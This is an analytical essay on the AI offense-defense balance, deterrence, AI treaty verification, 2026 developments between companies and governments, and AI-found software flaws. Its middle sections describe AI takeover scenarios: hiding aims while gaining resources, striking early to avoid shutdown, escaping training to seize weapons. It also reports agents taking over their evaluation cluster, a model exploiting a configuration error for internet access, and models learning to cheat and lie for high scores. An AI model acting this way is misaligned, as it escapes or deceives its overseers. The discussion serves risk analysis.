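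Two commenters defended MAIM under the article. One, who wrote on behalf of the paper, proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter expected this to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. But if AI takes over research gradually, governments may still disagree about when a project has crossed the line. The other thought Wildeford and Delaney had partly misread the proposal. Attacks by AI systems may be hard to trace, the commenter argued, but MAIM is about attacks on AI projects, and everyone would know who had fired a missile at a data center. That is right about missiles, but the argument is weaker for covert sabotage, where the attacker may be trying to hide.

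The second commenter also conceded that poor visibility and uncertain results make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The proposed remedy was for states to deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable, for example by concentrating their chips in a few large sites and not hardening them. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security has to be strong enough to keep small groups from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. The two policies in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore conflict, because a developer who tightens security against thieves may also shut out the saboteurs on whom deterrence depends.

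Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a longer reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not this is stable, and governments can only try to make the threats less dangerous. A 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, gives this prediction some support. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers what the United States could do if China were first to develop AI that matches human reasoning, including cyberattacks and, as the last and most dangerous option, bombing. TechRadar adds that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centers and knocked some American military capabilities offline. So strategists take sabotage seriously,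 but we can't tell from this whether threatening it would deter a rival.

### Why attack is often easier to build

Most attackers are much weaker than a superpower, but there is a more general reason to expect many of them to do well. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI itself neutral, since a program that recognizes patterns can help a defender spot an intruder or help the intruder avoid notice. But they think the attacker often has the easier engineering job, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. For example, one person can make a convincing fake video with widely available tools, while the people countering it must detect it across many platforms and keep adapting as the fakes improve.

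Corsi and colleagues sort the influences on the balance between attackers and defenders into six groups: what a model can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society that receives it. Several of these help both sides. For example, a hospital can adapt an open-weight model to its security needs, but a criminal can also adapt one to attack the hospital.

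Attack tools may be easier to build and deploy than defensive ones, but that doesn't determine who wins. Defense can take more resources than attack and still succeed if far more people contribute to it.

### Whether an attacker needs only one success

People who think cybersecurity favors attackers often say that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, examined this and other familiar arguments in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, then asked how AI at several levels of ability would change each. He found no single answer as to which side AI would help. He calls his assessments preliminary, and they are reasoned judgments rather than measurements.

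The slogan is roughly true of whole campaigns. An attacker who fails can usually try again, and one break-in may be enough to steal the data. Within a campaign, however, the attacker may have to get a message past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send out data without triggering a monitor, and the defender needs to stop only one of these steps.

Suppose a campaign has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The whole campaign succeeds one time in 32, but an attacker who runs 100 campaigns has about a 96% chance of getting in at least once. Now suppose AI lets the attacker run 1,000 campaigns in the same time. To keep the expected number of break-ins unchanged, the defender has to make each campaign a tenth as likely to succeed, which means cutting the attacker's chance at each step from 50% to about 32%. Moderate improvements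 in defense at every step can therefore offset a large increase in attacks, provided that the defenses fail independently and AI doesn't also make the attacker better at each step.

Repeated attempts also have drawbacks for the attacker. A failed attack can reveal the attacker's methods, and defenders can sometimes trace it to its source and disrupt the next one. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network has to break in again each time the defenders expel it.

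In an example from Lohn, a defensive AI finds and blocks a million likely methods of attack, while an inferior attacking AI finds only 1,000. The attacker still has a way in if any of its 1,000 is missing from the million. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the outcome depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. If both search at random, the attacker may well hold a method that the defender missed. If the better AI finds everything that the weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in. So the slogan becomes less accurate as the two searches overlap more, and it is least accurate when defenders have a better version of the attacker's own tool.

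### How AI changes the other asymmetries

Defenders build the network that an attacker has to cross. They choose its software and decide which machines can connect. Large companies do this well, but most organizations don't. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could protect themselves about as well as the best-defended companies do now. They might even be harder targets, because they have less to protect. Defenders could also use more software whose security they can prove mathematically. Even a superhuman AI could not break such software directly, though it could attack the hardware or another assumption the proof relies on.

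Defenders can also run large AI models beside the systems they protect. A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws. An intruder who scanned it there, or copied it out for analysis, would risk detection. This advantage disappears with open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers.

Defenders outnumber attackers, which helps them partly because they can quickly share what they learn about a new attack, while attackers who share their methods risk warning the defenders. AI could help defenders share faster, but it could also turn unskilled people into capable attackers.

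Attackers often choose their targets. A criminal who wants a ransom can look for the school or hospital with the worst security. AI could reduce the number of easy targets, but only if the weakest organizations use it.

Defenders also have to keep their systems working. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted many other businesses, so organizations have good reason to test a fix before installing it. An attacker whose tool crashes loses much less. AI could speed up the testing, but users may not tolerate more restarts. Organizations may also need approval to buy a security tool or wipe an infected computer, and a better model doesn't remove that requirement. A criminal can start using a new model the day it appears, so these delays harm defenders more when AI is improving quickly.

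AI could affect several of the remaining arguments in either direction.

| Argument | How AI could help defenders | How AI could help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense can be resilient | It may find dangers that people would miss | It may replace manual controls that people could fall back on |
| Defenders can observe their networks | It can read records that people have to discard | Attackers may deceive the AI that does the watching |
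| Attack takes time | It may detect intruders sooner | It may fit months of preparation into days |
| Offense risks escalation | It may misjudge what will provoke a rival, so leaders hesitate to use it | It may make fewer errors, so leaders approve more attacks |
| Defense has systemic vulnerabilities | It can trace which components many systems rely on | It may make systems more complex, with more components to attack |

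### An attacker outside human control

The attackers Lohn describes are mostly people and states, and many of them have something to lose, but an AI system outside human control might not. It can't go to prison, and a threat to bomb a country may not deter it.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) asks whether AI systems that do what their operators intend could stop one that tries to take over. It describes two forms an attempt might take. An AI might make itself useful throughout the economy, hide its aims while it gains resources, and strike only when it is likely to win. A weaker AI might instead attack early, perhaps by disrupting power and finance, because it expects its developer to shut it down or replace it. Defenders would have a better chance against the early attack, which would also warn them about later ones.

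A hostile AI can steal money and copy itself onto any server it breaks into, but a defensive AI has an owner who is liable for what it does. A private security company's AI may have few legal powers beyond the clients' own machines. A police AI could act only after another AI had broken the law, and only in its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but would risk starting a war. The law may even forbid a useful countermeasure. Barten and Martin mention vaccines that spread from person to person, and are unsure whether these would be legal or acceptable.

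The law also gives defenders some advantages. They can use money and staff openly and cooperate with the authorities. A government could give defensive AI wider powers, though Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might themselves threaten citizens.

Defenders also have to keep society running. Switching off every data center might stop a hostile AI, but it would also stop the hospitals and payment systems that use those data centers. An AI that no longer needs human labor, as in O'Keefe's example, could cause damage that its opponents would have to avoid causing.

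Barten and Martin add what they call the single domain theorem. An AI that can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, has beaten the whole defense if that victory is enough for a takeover. This is nearly true by definition, so the dispute is over whether any such domain exists. In their example, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Defenders could interrupt this at any step.

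Having more routes to a takeover helps the attacker, even though extra steps help the defender. If there were five independent routes and defenders had a 95% chance of blocking each, they would have only a 77% chance of blocking all five.

Nuclear weapons may be the most worrying route, because they already exist. Seth Herd, who commented on the analysis, considers them the biggest risk, "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". He recommends Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which discusses how to defend against this danger. The danger complicates the hope that deterrence will make up for weak defenses, because a hostile AI could use the same arsenals that deter governments.

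### Many aligned systems against a few hostile ones

A common reply, which Barten and Martin associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that good AI systems will stop bad ones. If thousands of aligned systems, which reliably do what their operators intend, are guarding networks and sharing what they find, a single rogue system of similar ability starts with far fewer resources. Even if it defeats some of them, the others may be able to contain it.

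In Barten and Martin's worked example, an AI that manages logistics passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other systems. Separate security and monitoring systems detect the unusual traffic and computing use. Other AI tools help people understand the warnings, and the people isolate the rogue AI before it can do much more. The defense works even though the first safeguard failed. But Barten and Martin wrote the story so that the AI leaves visible traces and moves slowly enough for people to respond.

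The reply also assumes that aligned systems are built first and are already in use where the attack occurs. This may be hardest when a model is new. If a developer's most capable system turns out to be hostile, it may attack from inside the laboratory while hospitals and power companies are still using older models. Aligned systems could then outnumber hostile ones and still be too weak or too late to stop the attack.

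The aligned systems would also have to be reliable, and their failures would have to be mostly independent. If copies of one model all failed in the same way, a large part of the defense could turn against its owners. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems could win a conflict with people without being much smarter than them, if they came to outnumber people and control more resources, and then coordinated. The large number of AI systems is therefore reassuring only if most of them stay on the human side.

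Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, doubts that current methods can ensure this. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He points to the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. In his view, the agents did almost everything a takeover attempt would involve, but they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

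Those are large exceptions, since an agent that only pursues a high score may stop once it has one. Still, the incident is evidence that uncontrolled systems may not appear one at a time. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he hopes people will do better.

Herd only partly accepts the reply about good AI systems. He thinks defensive measures could work against AI of roughly human ability, but not against a system that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. He therefore expects these measures to improve safety for months to years. Christiano would slow AI development now, until governments and developers have the security and oversight they would need to stop it later.

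## The case that defensive AI drives a race no treaty can freeze

Christiano would like to slow AI development for a long time, which would probably require an agreement between the United States and China. Some people doubt that any such agreement could last, even if neither country wants a war.

Suppose the American government expects attackers to use AI to find flaws in its power grid. It needs an AI about as good at finding them, so that it can repair them first. But the same model could find flaws in the Chinese grid, and Chinese officials who learn about it can't tell which use the Americans intend. They build a similar model to protect themselves, and American officials can't tell what that one is for either. Both governments then have reason to refuse a limit on AI, because a rival might secretly break it and because it would stop them from improving their own defenses. A treaty also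 wouldn't bind criminals or AI systems outside human control, so governments would need those defenses even if they trusted each other completely.

The United States and the Soviet Union could sign the ABM Treaty partly because neither had a missile defense worth keeping, whereas a government that accepted limits on AI might be giving up defenses that work.

### When safety measures look like threats

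In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis also worked out when states that only want to be safe will frighten each other into an arms race. He thought it depended on the offense-defense balance and on whether a state can tell a rival's offensive weapons from its defensive ones.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and it pays to strike first | The security dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often all be safe |
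| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warning signs | Doubly stable |

Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous case. Leaders believed attacking gave a big advantage, saw little difference between an army meant for defense and one meant for invasion, and hurried to mobilize first once war seemed likely. Jervis considered most of history less dangerous. Armies could be used for either purpose, but attacking was usually harder, so a state that added troops gained more safety than its neighbors lost.

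Jervis also thought that the European powers before 1914 could have been in the doubly stable case if they had understood their own technology. France and Germany could both have made their borders very hard to cross. Leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance can therefore matter as much as the balance itself, and governments that wrongly think AI favors attackers may race.

AI models that find software flaws belong in the top row of the table, because the search is the same whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. It is harder to say which column they belong in. If the flaw-count model is roughly right, better AI favors attackers at first and defenders later, so rivals would start in the doubly dangerous case and move to the milder one. A treaty that froze AI too early could keep them in the first. With engineered pathogens, attackers may keep the advantage for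 much longer.

The defenses these models help build are often easy to recognize, though. Jervis pointed out that a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. Similarly, Chinese officials have no reason to worry when an American hospital updates its software or filters its air, but they do have reason to worry about the model that found the software's flaws and about any flaws its owner kept secret.

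### The cost of being cheated

Jervis considered the fear of being cheated the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A country can wait to see what a rival does if it could survive the rival's cheating, but otherwise it has to assume the worst. When American officials argued over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People who disagree about an AI treaty likewise often disagree about how much harm a cheater could do before the others noticed and caught up.

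He used two games to explain what an agreement can achieve. In a stag hunt, the hunters all most want to catch the stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects the others are about to leave. Good inspections can solve this problem by removing the suspicion. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the others cooperate, so a treaty also has to penalize cheating.

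Arguments for racing sometimes leave out cooperation. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, their railways would cancel out. He concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis noted, never mentioned that both countries could choose not to.

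### Technologies that resist arms control

A treaty on AI would also have to deal with civilian uses. Inspectors need to see enough to catch a violation, but a government won't let them see so much that the inspection becomes spying. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that this balance is harder to strike for some technologies than for others. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to examine it closely. If armed forces and businesses use the technology everywhere, a close examination will reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. A technology with both problems falls into what the paper calls the "dead zone."

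Long-range rockets show how much the first problem matters. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States asked for inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

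By contrast, several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much.

Nuclear technology is also hard to classify, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, and inspectors who visit an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's military. Many governments have therefore accepted intrusive inspections.

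Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies this way, counting some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, and biological and space technology in their later periods. Only biological weapons got a treaty while they were in the zone, and that treaty has no system for checking compliance. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to fail for the same reason.

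Five cases is a small sample, and motor vehicles are a weak case because the data set records no agreement on them that governments even considered. Vaynman and Volpe also left out components such as microprocessors, because a chip is not a weapon by itself. Their evidence therefore counts against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI, but it doesn't test a limit on chips. Treaty advocates can also take some hope from rockets, which were never in the dead zone. Limits on rockets became much easier to verify once governments built and deployed military rockets differently from civilian ones.

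### Limits on chips and training runs

Advocates of a treaty would limit the size of AI projects, whatever their purpose. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Few companies can make these chips, and large data centers are hard to hide. If the same limit applied to an army and a hospital, inspectors could measure a project's size without working out what it was for.

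Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below outside estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Owners would have to keep all but small groups of AI chips in declared facilities. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could not build much more capable systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

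Yonadav Shavit described a way to check such limits in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest combining several largely independent checks, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices, and protection for employees who report violations. A cheater would have to get past all of them, though engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology.

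These proposals make it much easier to detect a violation, but they don't remove the risk of spying. The same data centers may serve banks, drug companies and armies. A government would have to trust that a rival's monitoring device reported only the size of a training run and nothing about its content.

A limit on computing power also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 16 times the legal limit today would fit under the limit in four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research. But research into more efficient training looks much like other computer science and doesn't need a large building, so restricting it brings back the detection problem that the chip limits were meant to avoid.

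### An exemption for defense

If governments resist a freeze because they need better defenses, a treaty could exempt defensive work, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. The convention prohibits biological agents only in types and quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification, so a country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

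The exemption can also make defensive work look like a violation. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. US officials said they needed to understand the threat to defend against it, but some arms control experts thought that building the bomblet broke the treaty. The same dispute would arise constantly with AI, because one of the best ways to test a computer's defenses is to attack them.

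The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better exemption. A country may keep the most dangerous chemical agents for protective research, but no more than one tonne in total, and inspectors visit the places that make them. A similar rule for AI might let each country run a larger model at one declared site, only to find and repair software flaws. But a country could copy a trained model many times, which it can't do with nerve agent. Inspectors would have to keep checking that no copy had left the site and that the operators had not used the model for anything else. They would also need to know whether the operators reported every flaw the model found, because a flaw kept secret could be used as a weapon.

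### What a cheater would gain

The flaw-count model gives a rough idea of how much cheating would matter. Suppose a treaty limits everyone to AI that finds 90% of the 100 flaws in some software, and defenders fix all the flaws they find. As before, an attacker who obeys the limit can use nine of the ten that remain. An attacker who secretly builds a model that finds 99% can use 9.9, a gain of less than one flaw.

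Without the treaty, both sides might have reached 99%, leaving the attacker with only about one usable flaw. The treaty therefore gives the attacker about eight more usable flaws even if everyone obeys it, and cheating adds another 0.9. On these assumptions, most of the harm from a freeze comes from the defensive work it prevents, although critics of treaties usually worry more about cheating.

Different assumptions can reverse this.

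| Assumption | Everyone stays at 90% | Only the attacker reaches 99% | Everyone reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix everything they find | 9 | 9.9 | about 1 |
| Defenders fix half of what they find | 49.5 | about 54 | about 50 |
| The better model finds everything the weaker one finds, and more | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The better model also finds 99% of 50 flaws of a new kind | 9 | about 59 | about 1.5 |

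If defenders fix only half of what they find, better AI on both sides doesn't help them, so they lose nothing from a freeze that everyone obeys. An attacker who cheats gains about five flaws to exploit. Hospitals and utilities that install updates slowly may be defenders of this kind.

The original calculation also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If two equally good models instead find exactly the same flaws, an attacker has none left to exploit once the defenders repair them all. An attacker with a secretly better model would still have nine flaws that the defenders' model couldn't find, so all of the danger would come from cheating.

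A freeze is most dangerous if new models find new kinds of flaw. In the last row, the better model finds nearly all of 50 flaws that the frozen models can't recognize. Defenders would have fixed none of them, so a cheater would have about 59 usable flaws, while an attacker who obeyed the treaty would have nine. The treaty's value would then depend on how well inspections caught cheaters. These counts also leave out a better model's other advantages. For example, it might combine several flaws into one attack faster than people could respond.

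Governments can't use these numbers to decide whether to sign a treaty, because nobody knows in advance which flaws the next model will find. But the numbers do show that the fear of cheating is different from the fear of weak defenses. Inspections would ease the first, but they would ease the second only if defenders could keep improving with the models they already had.

### Pauses by single companies

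In a binding freeze, several governments would accept a limit, let others check that they obeyed it, and face consequences if they didn't. Nobody has tried this with AI. In 2026 some companies paused parts of their own work, but each could resume at any time.

In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jervis's theory would lead us to expect this from a company that thought it couldn't risk being overtaken.

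Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later in the year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

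So companies can sometimes pause despite competition. But these pauses were short, and the companies took them to repair their own security. A company that expects to resume work within weeks risks much less than a country that accepts a limit for years.

OpenAI continued its defensive work during the September pause by telling teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted computer systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. This supports treaty advocates by showing that defenders can find new flaws while training is stopped. But inspectors would also have the difficult job of distinguishing agents testing a system from agents attacking it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations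 that had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified the company's repairs to the weaknesses they found. Inspectors from a rival country would probably get less access than they did.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. A company can accept evaluators without falling far behind its competitors. It would lose much more ground by slowing down alone, and neither company promised to do that.

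President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on September 29. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may make the companies more careful, but it doesn't freeze the race.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

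The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to a freeze, also discussed AI in 2026. In September they made AI part of their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. At a summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the discussion and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which use different names for the dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI." Both statements describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

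An incident channel could still make cheating and accidents less dangerous if it gave each country an earlier warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. He suggests these might include an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both a reason to keep racing.

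US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader aims in a speech before the leaders met again in November. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences.

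Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes China's official news agency as saying that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an additional agreement on minimum safety rules but gives little detail, and the other accounts of the meeting do not confirm it.

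The understanding about military decisions limits how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to develop it. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. This outcome fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory well, because the two governments agreed to something that required neither inspections nor giving up any defensive AI.

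On the day of the meeting, the United States also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the things that could strain relations. Export controls are a one-sided version of what treaty advocates want, since they limit a rival's computing power but not that of the country imposing them. They show that a government can treat chips as something to count and control. But the new rule was meant to close loopholes that Chinese companies had used, so the existing controls had not worked perfectly.

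The events of 2026 fit the view that a freeze is impossible, but they are weaker evidence that defensive needs are the reason. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He talked about prosperity and American leadership, though he also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. A government that races out of fear might stop if inspectors could show that its rival had stopped too, but one that races because it expects to win has less reason to accept a limit, however good the inspections are.

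Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a cap on AI training runs to the other, so nobody knows whether China would refuse one or whether the two could agree on how to verify it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

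## How many software flaws AI found in 2026, and how many were fixed

A freeze on AI would do defenders little harm if they couldn't repair the flaws that existing models already find. In 2026, AI companies and software developers tested this ability on a huge scale. They found far more flaws than before, and how many they fixed depended largely on who owned the code.

### How a flaw gets fixed

Someone has to verify a newly discovered flaw by reproducing it and checking that an attacker could use it. The finder then reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, which they often do long after its release. Finders usually keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's first progress report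 on the program of that name, explains that the wait gives people time to update.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to work out what was wrong. People who haven't installed the patch may then be in more danger than before its release. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security company Mandiant found in November that at least one group of attackers now uses AI to turn newly released patches into working attacks without a person's help.

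### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA contest that Nouri cites, showed how well AI could find and patch flaws without waiting for a maintainer. In the August 2025 final, seven teams ran automatic systems on 54 million lines of code, based on real open-source software, in which the organizers had planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later recounted and found that it had planted only 63, so the corrected version of its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% of the flaws found and 68% patched.

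DARPA in one place describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but the 43 flaws patched are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. The organizers had also calculated the semifinal results as shares of the flaws planted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 22 of 59 flaws found and 15 of 59 patched. These totals combine the work of all the teams, so an organization running only one of the systems would probably have caught fewer flaws.

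The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in programs written in C, the language of most operating systems. The contest didn't score the slowest steps, such as getting a busy volunteer to accept a patch or a hospital to install it.

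### Project Glasswing's open-source scan

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not ready to release to the public. In the first month, these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, though companies worldwide use their code.

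By May 22 the open-source scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, and the model had rated 6,202 of them as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early in the 90-day period and partly because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

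The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has since published more, including a dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. The November counts below come from Anthropic (2026). For May, the number of reports comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the number of patches comes from The Hacker News (2026).

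| Flaws of every severity | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had made real progress by November, but a lack of time now explained less of the gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed. The 90-day period for every flaw reported by May 22 had ended by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would have fixed only about 40% of them. The true share is uncertain because some of the May reports may have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes.

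Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it, so dividing the 629 patches by the 37,966 candidates would make the scan look worse than it was. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% as real, including flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so the 94% may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed.

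More than 3,200 of the reports reached maintainers without an outside check. In October Anthropic also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and verify the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but gives more work to people who were already short of time.

### Code that defenders own

By contrast, Mozilla used the same model to find 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and fixed them all for that release. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and can change it without an outsider's permission.

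Anthropic saw the same difference among its customers. Companies used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster than the open-source projects mostly because they were repairing their own code. Similarly, Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

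These cases support the argument that defenders benefit from owning the systems under attack, but they also show how much that benefit depends on having engineers. An open-source maintainer owns the code just as Mozilla does, but may have only a few evenings a week to work on it.

### An outside audit of Glasswing

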